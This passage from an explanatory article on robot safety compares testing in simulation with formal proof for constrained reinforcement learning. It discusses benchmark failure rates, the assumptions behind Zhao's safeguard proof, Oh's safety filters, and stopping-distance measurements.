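The hardest objection is that some hazards, such as a power cable that no designer thought of, aren't in any simulator, so running more episodes won't reveal them. Designers can at least list the hazards they left out, and Yu and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, to allow for what the test missed. They also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. That is too simple for the test described here, which puts a zone in the robot's way in every episode. In a building where zones rarely block the route, the robot could well commit fewer violations per trip than in the test.

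### Proof instead of testing

Some researchers prefer to prove that a robot can't violate the constraint. This is especially useful for rare disasters, because a proof covers every episode, while testing needs three million episodes without a violation to support a violation rate of at most one in a million.

However, a proof about a mathematical model holds for a real robot only if the model fits the robot. Zhao and colleagues prove that their safeguard, which prevented all violations in Safety Gym, keeps a robot inside a safe region and brings it in if it starts outside. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the safeguard can query a simulator for that result. It treats the robot and the obstacles as circles on a plane. It also assumes that at most one obstacle at a time is close enough to be critical, so it does not cover a narrow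 gap between two pillars.

Such details mattered for the safety filters that Oh and colleagues tested. The results without violations came from a filter that simulates each action before the robot takes it and allows it only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. A second filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the robot is safe, and it let some violations through because the estimate was sometimes wrong. The first filter works because a stopped car is safe among fixed walls and pillars. It would need a different justification among gremlins, which can run into a stopped car.

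Proof and testing therefore work best together. If a proof assumes that the robot can always stop within 40 metres, somebody has to measure the stopping distances of real robots on the floors and with the worn brakes they will have at work. If 3,000 independent measured stops are all shorter than 40 metres, then by the same formula as before, this supports the claim that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of stops are longer.
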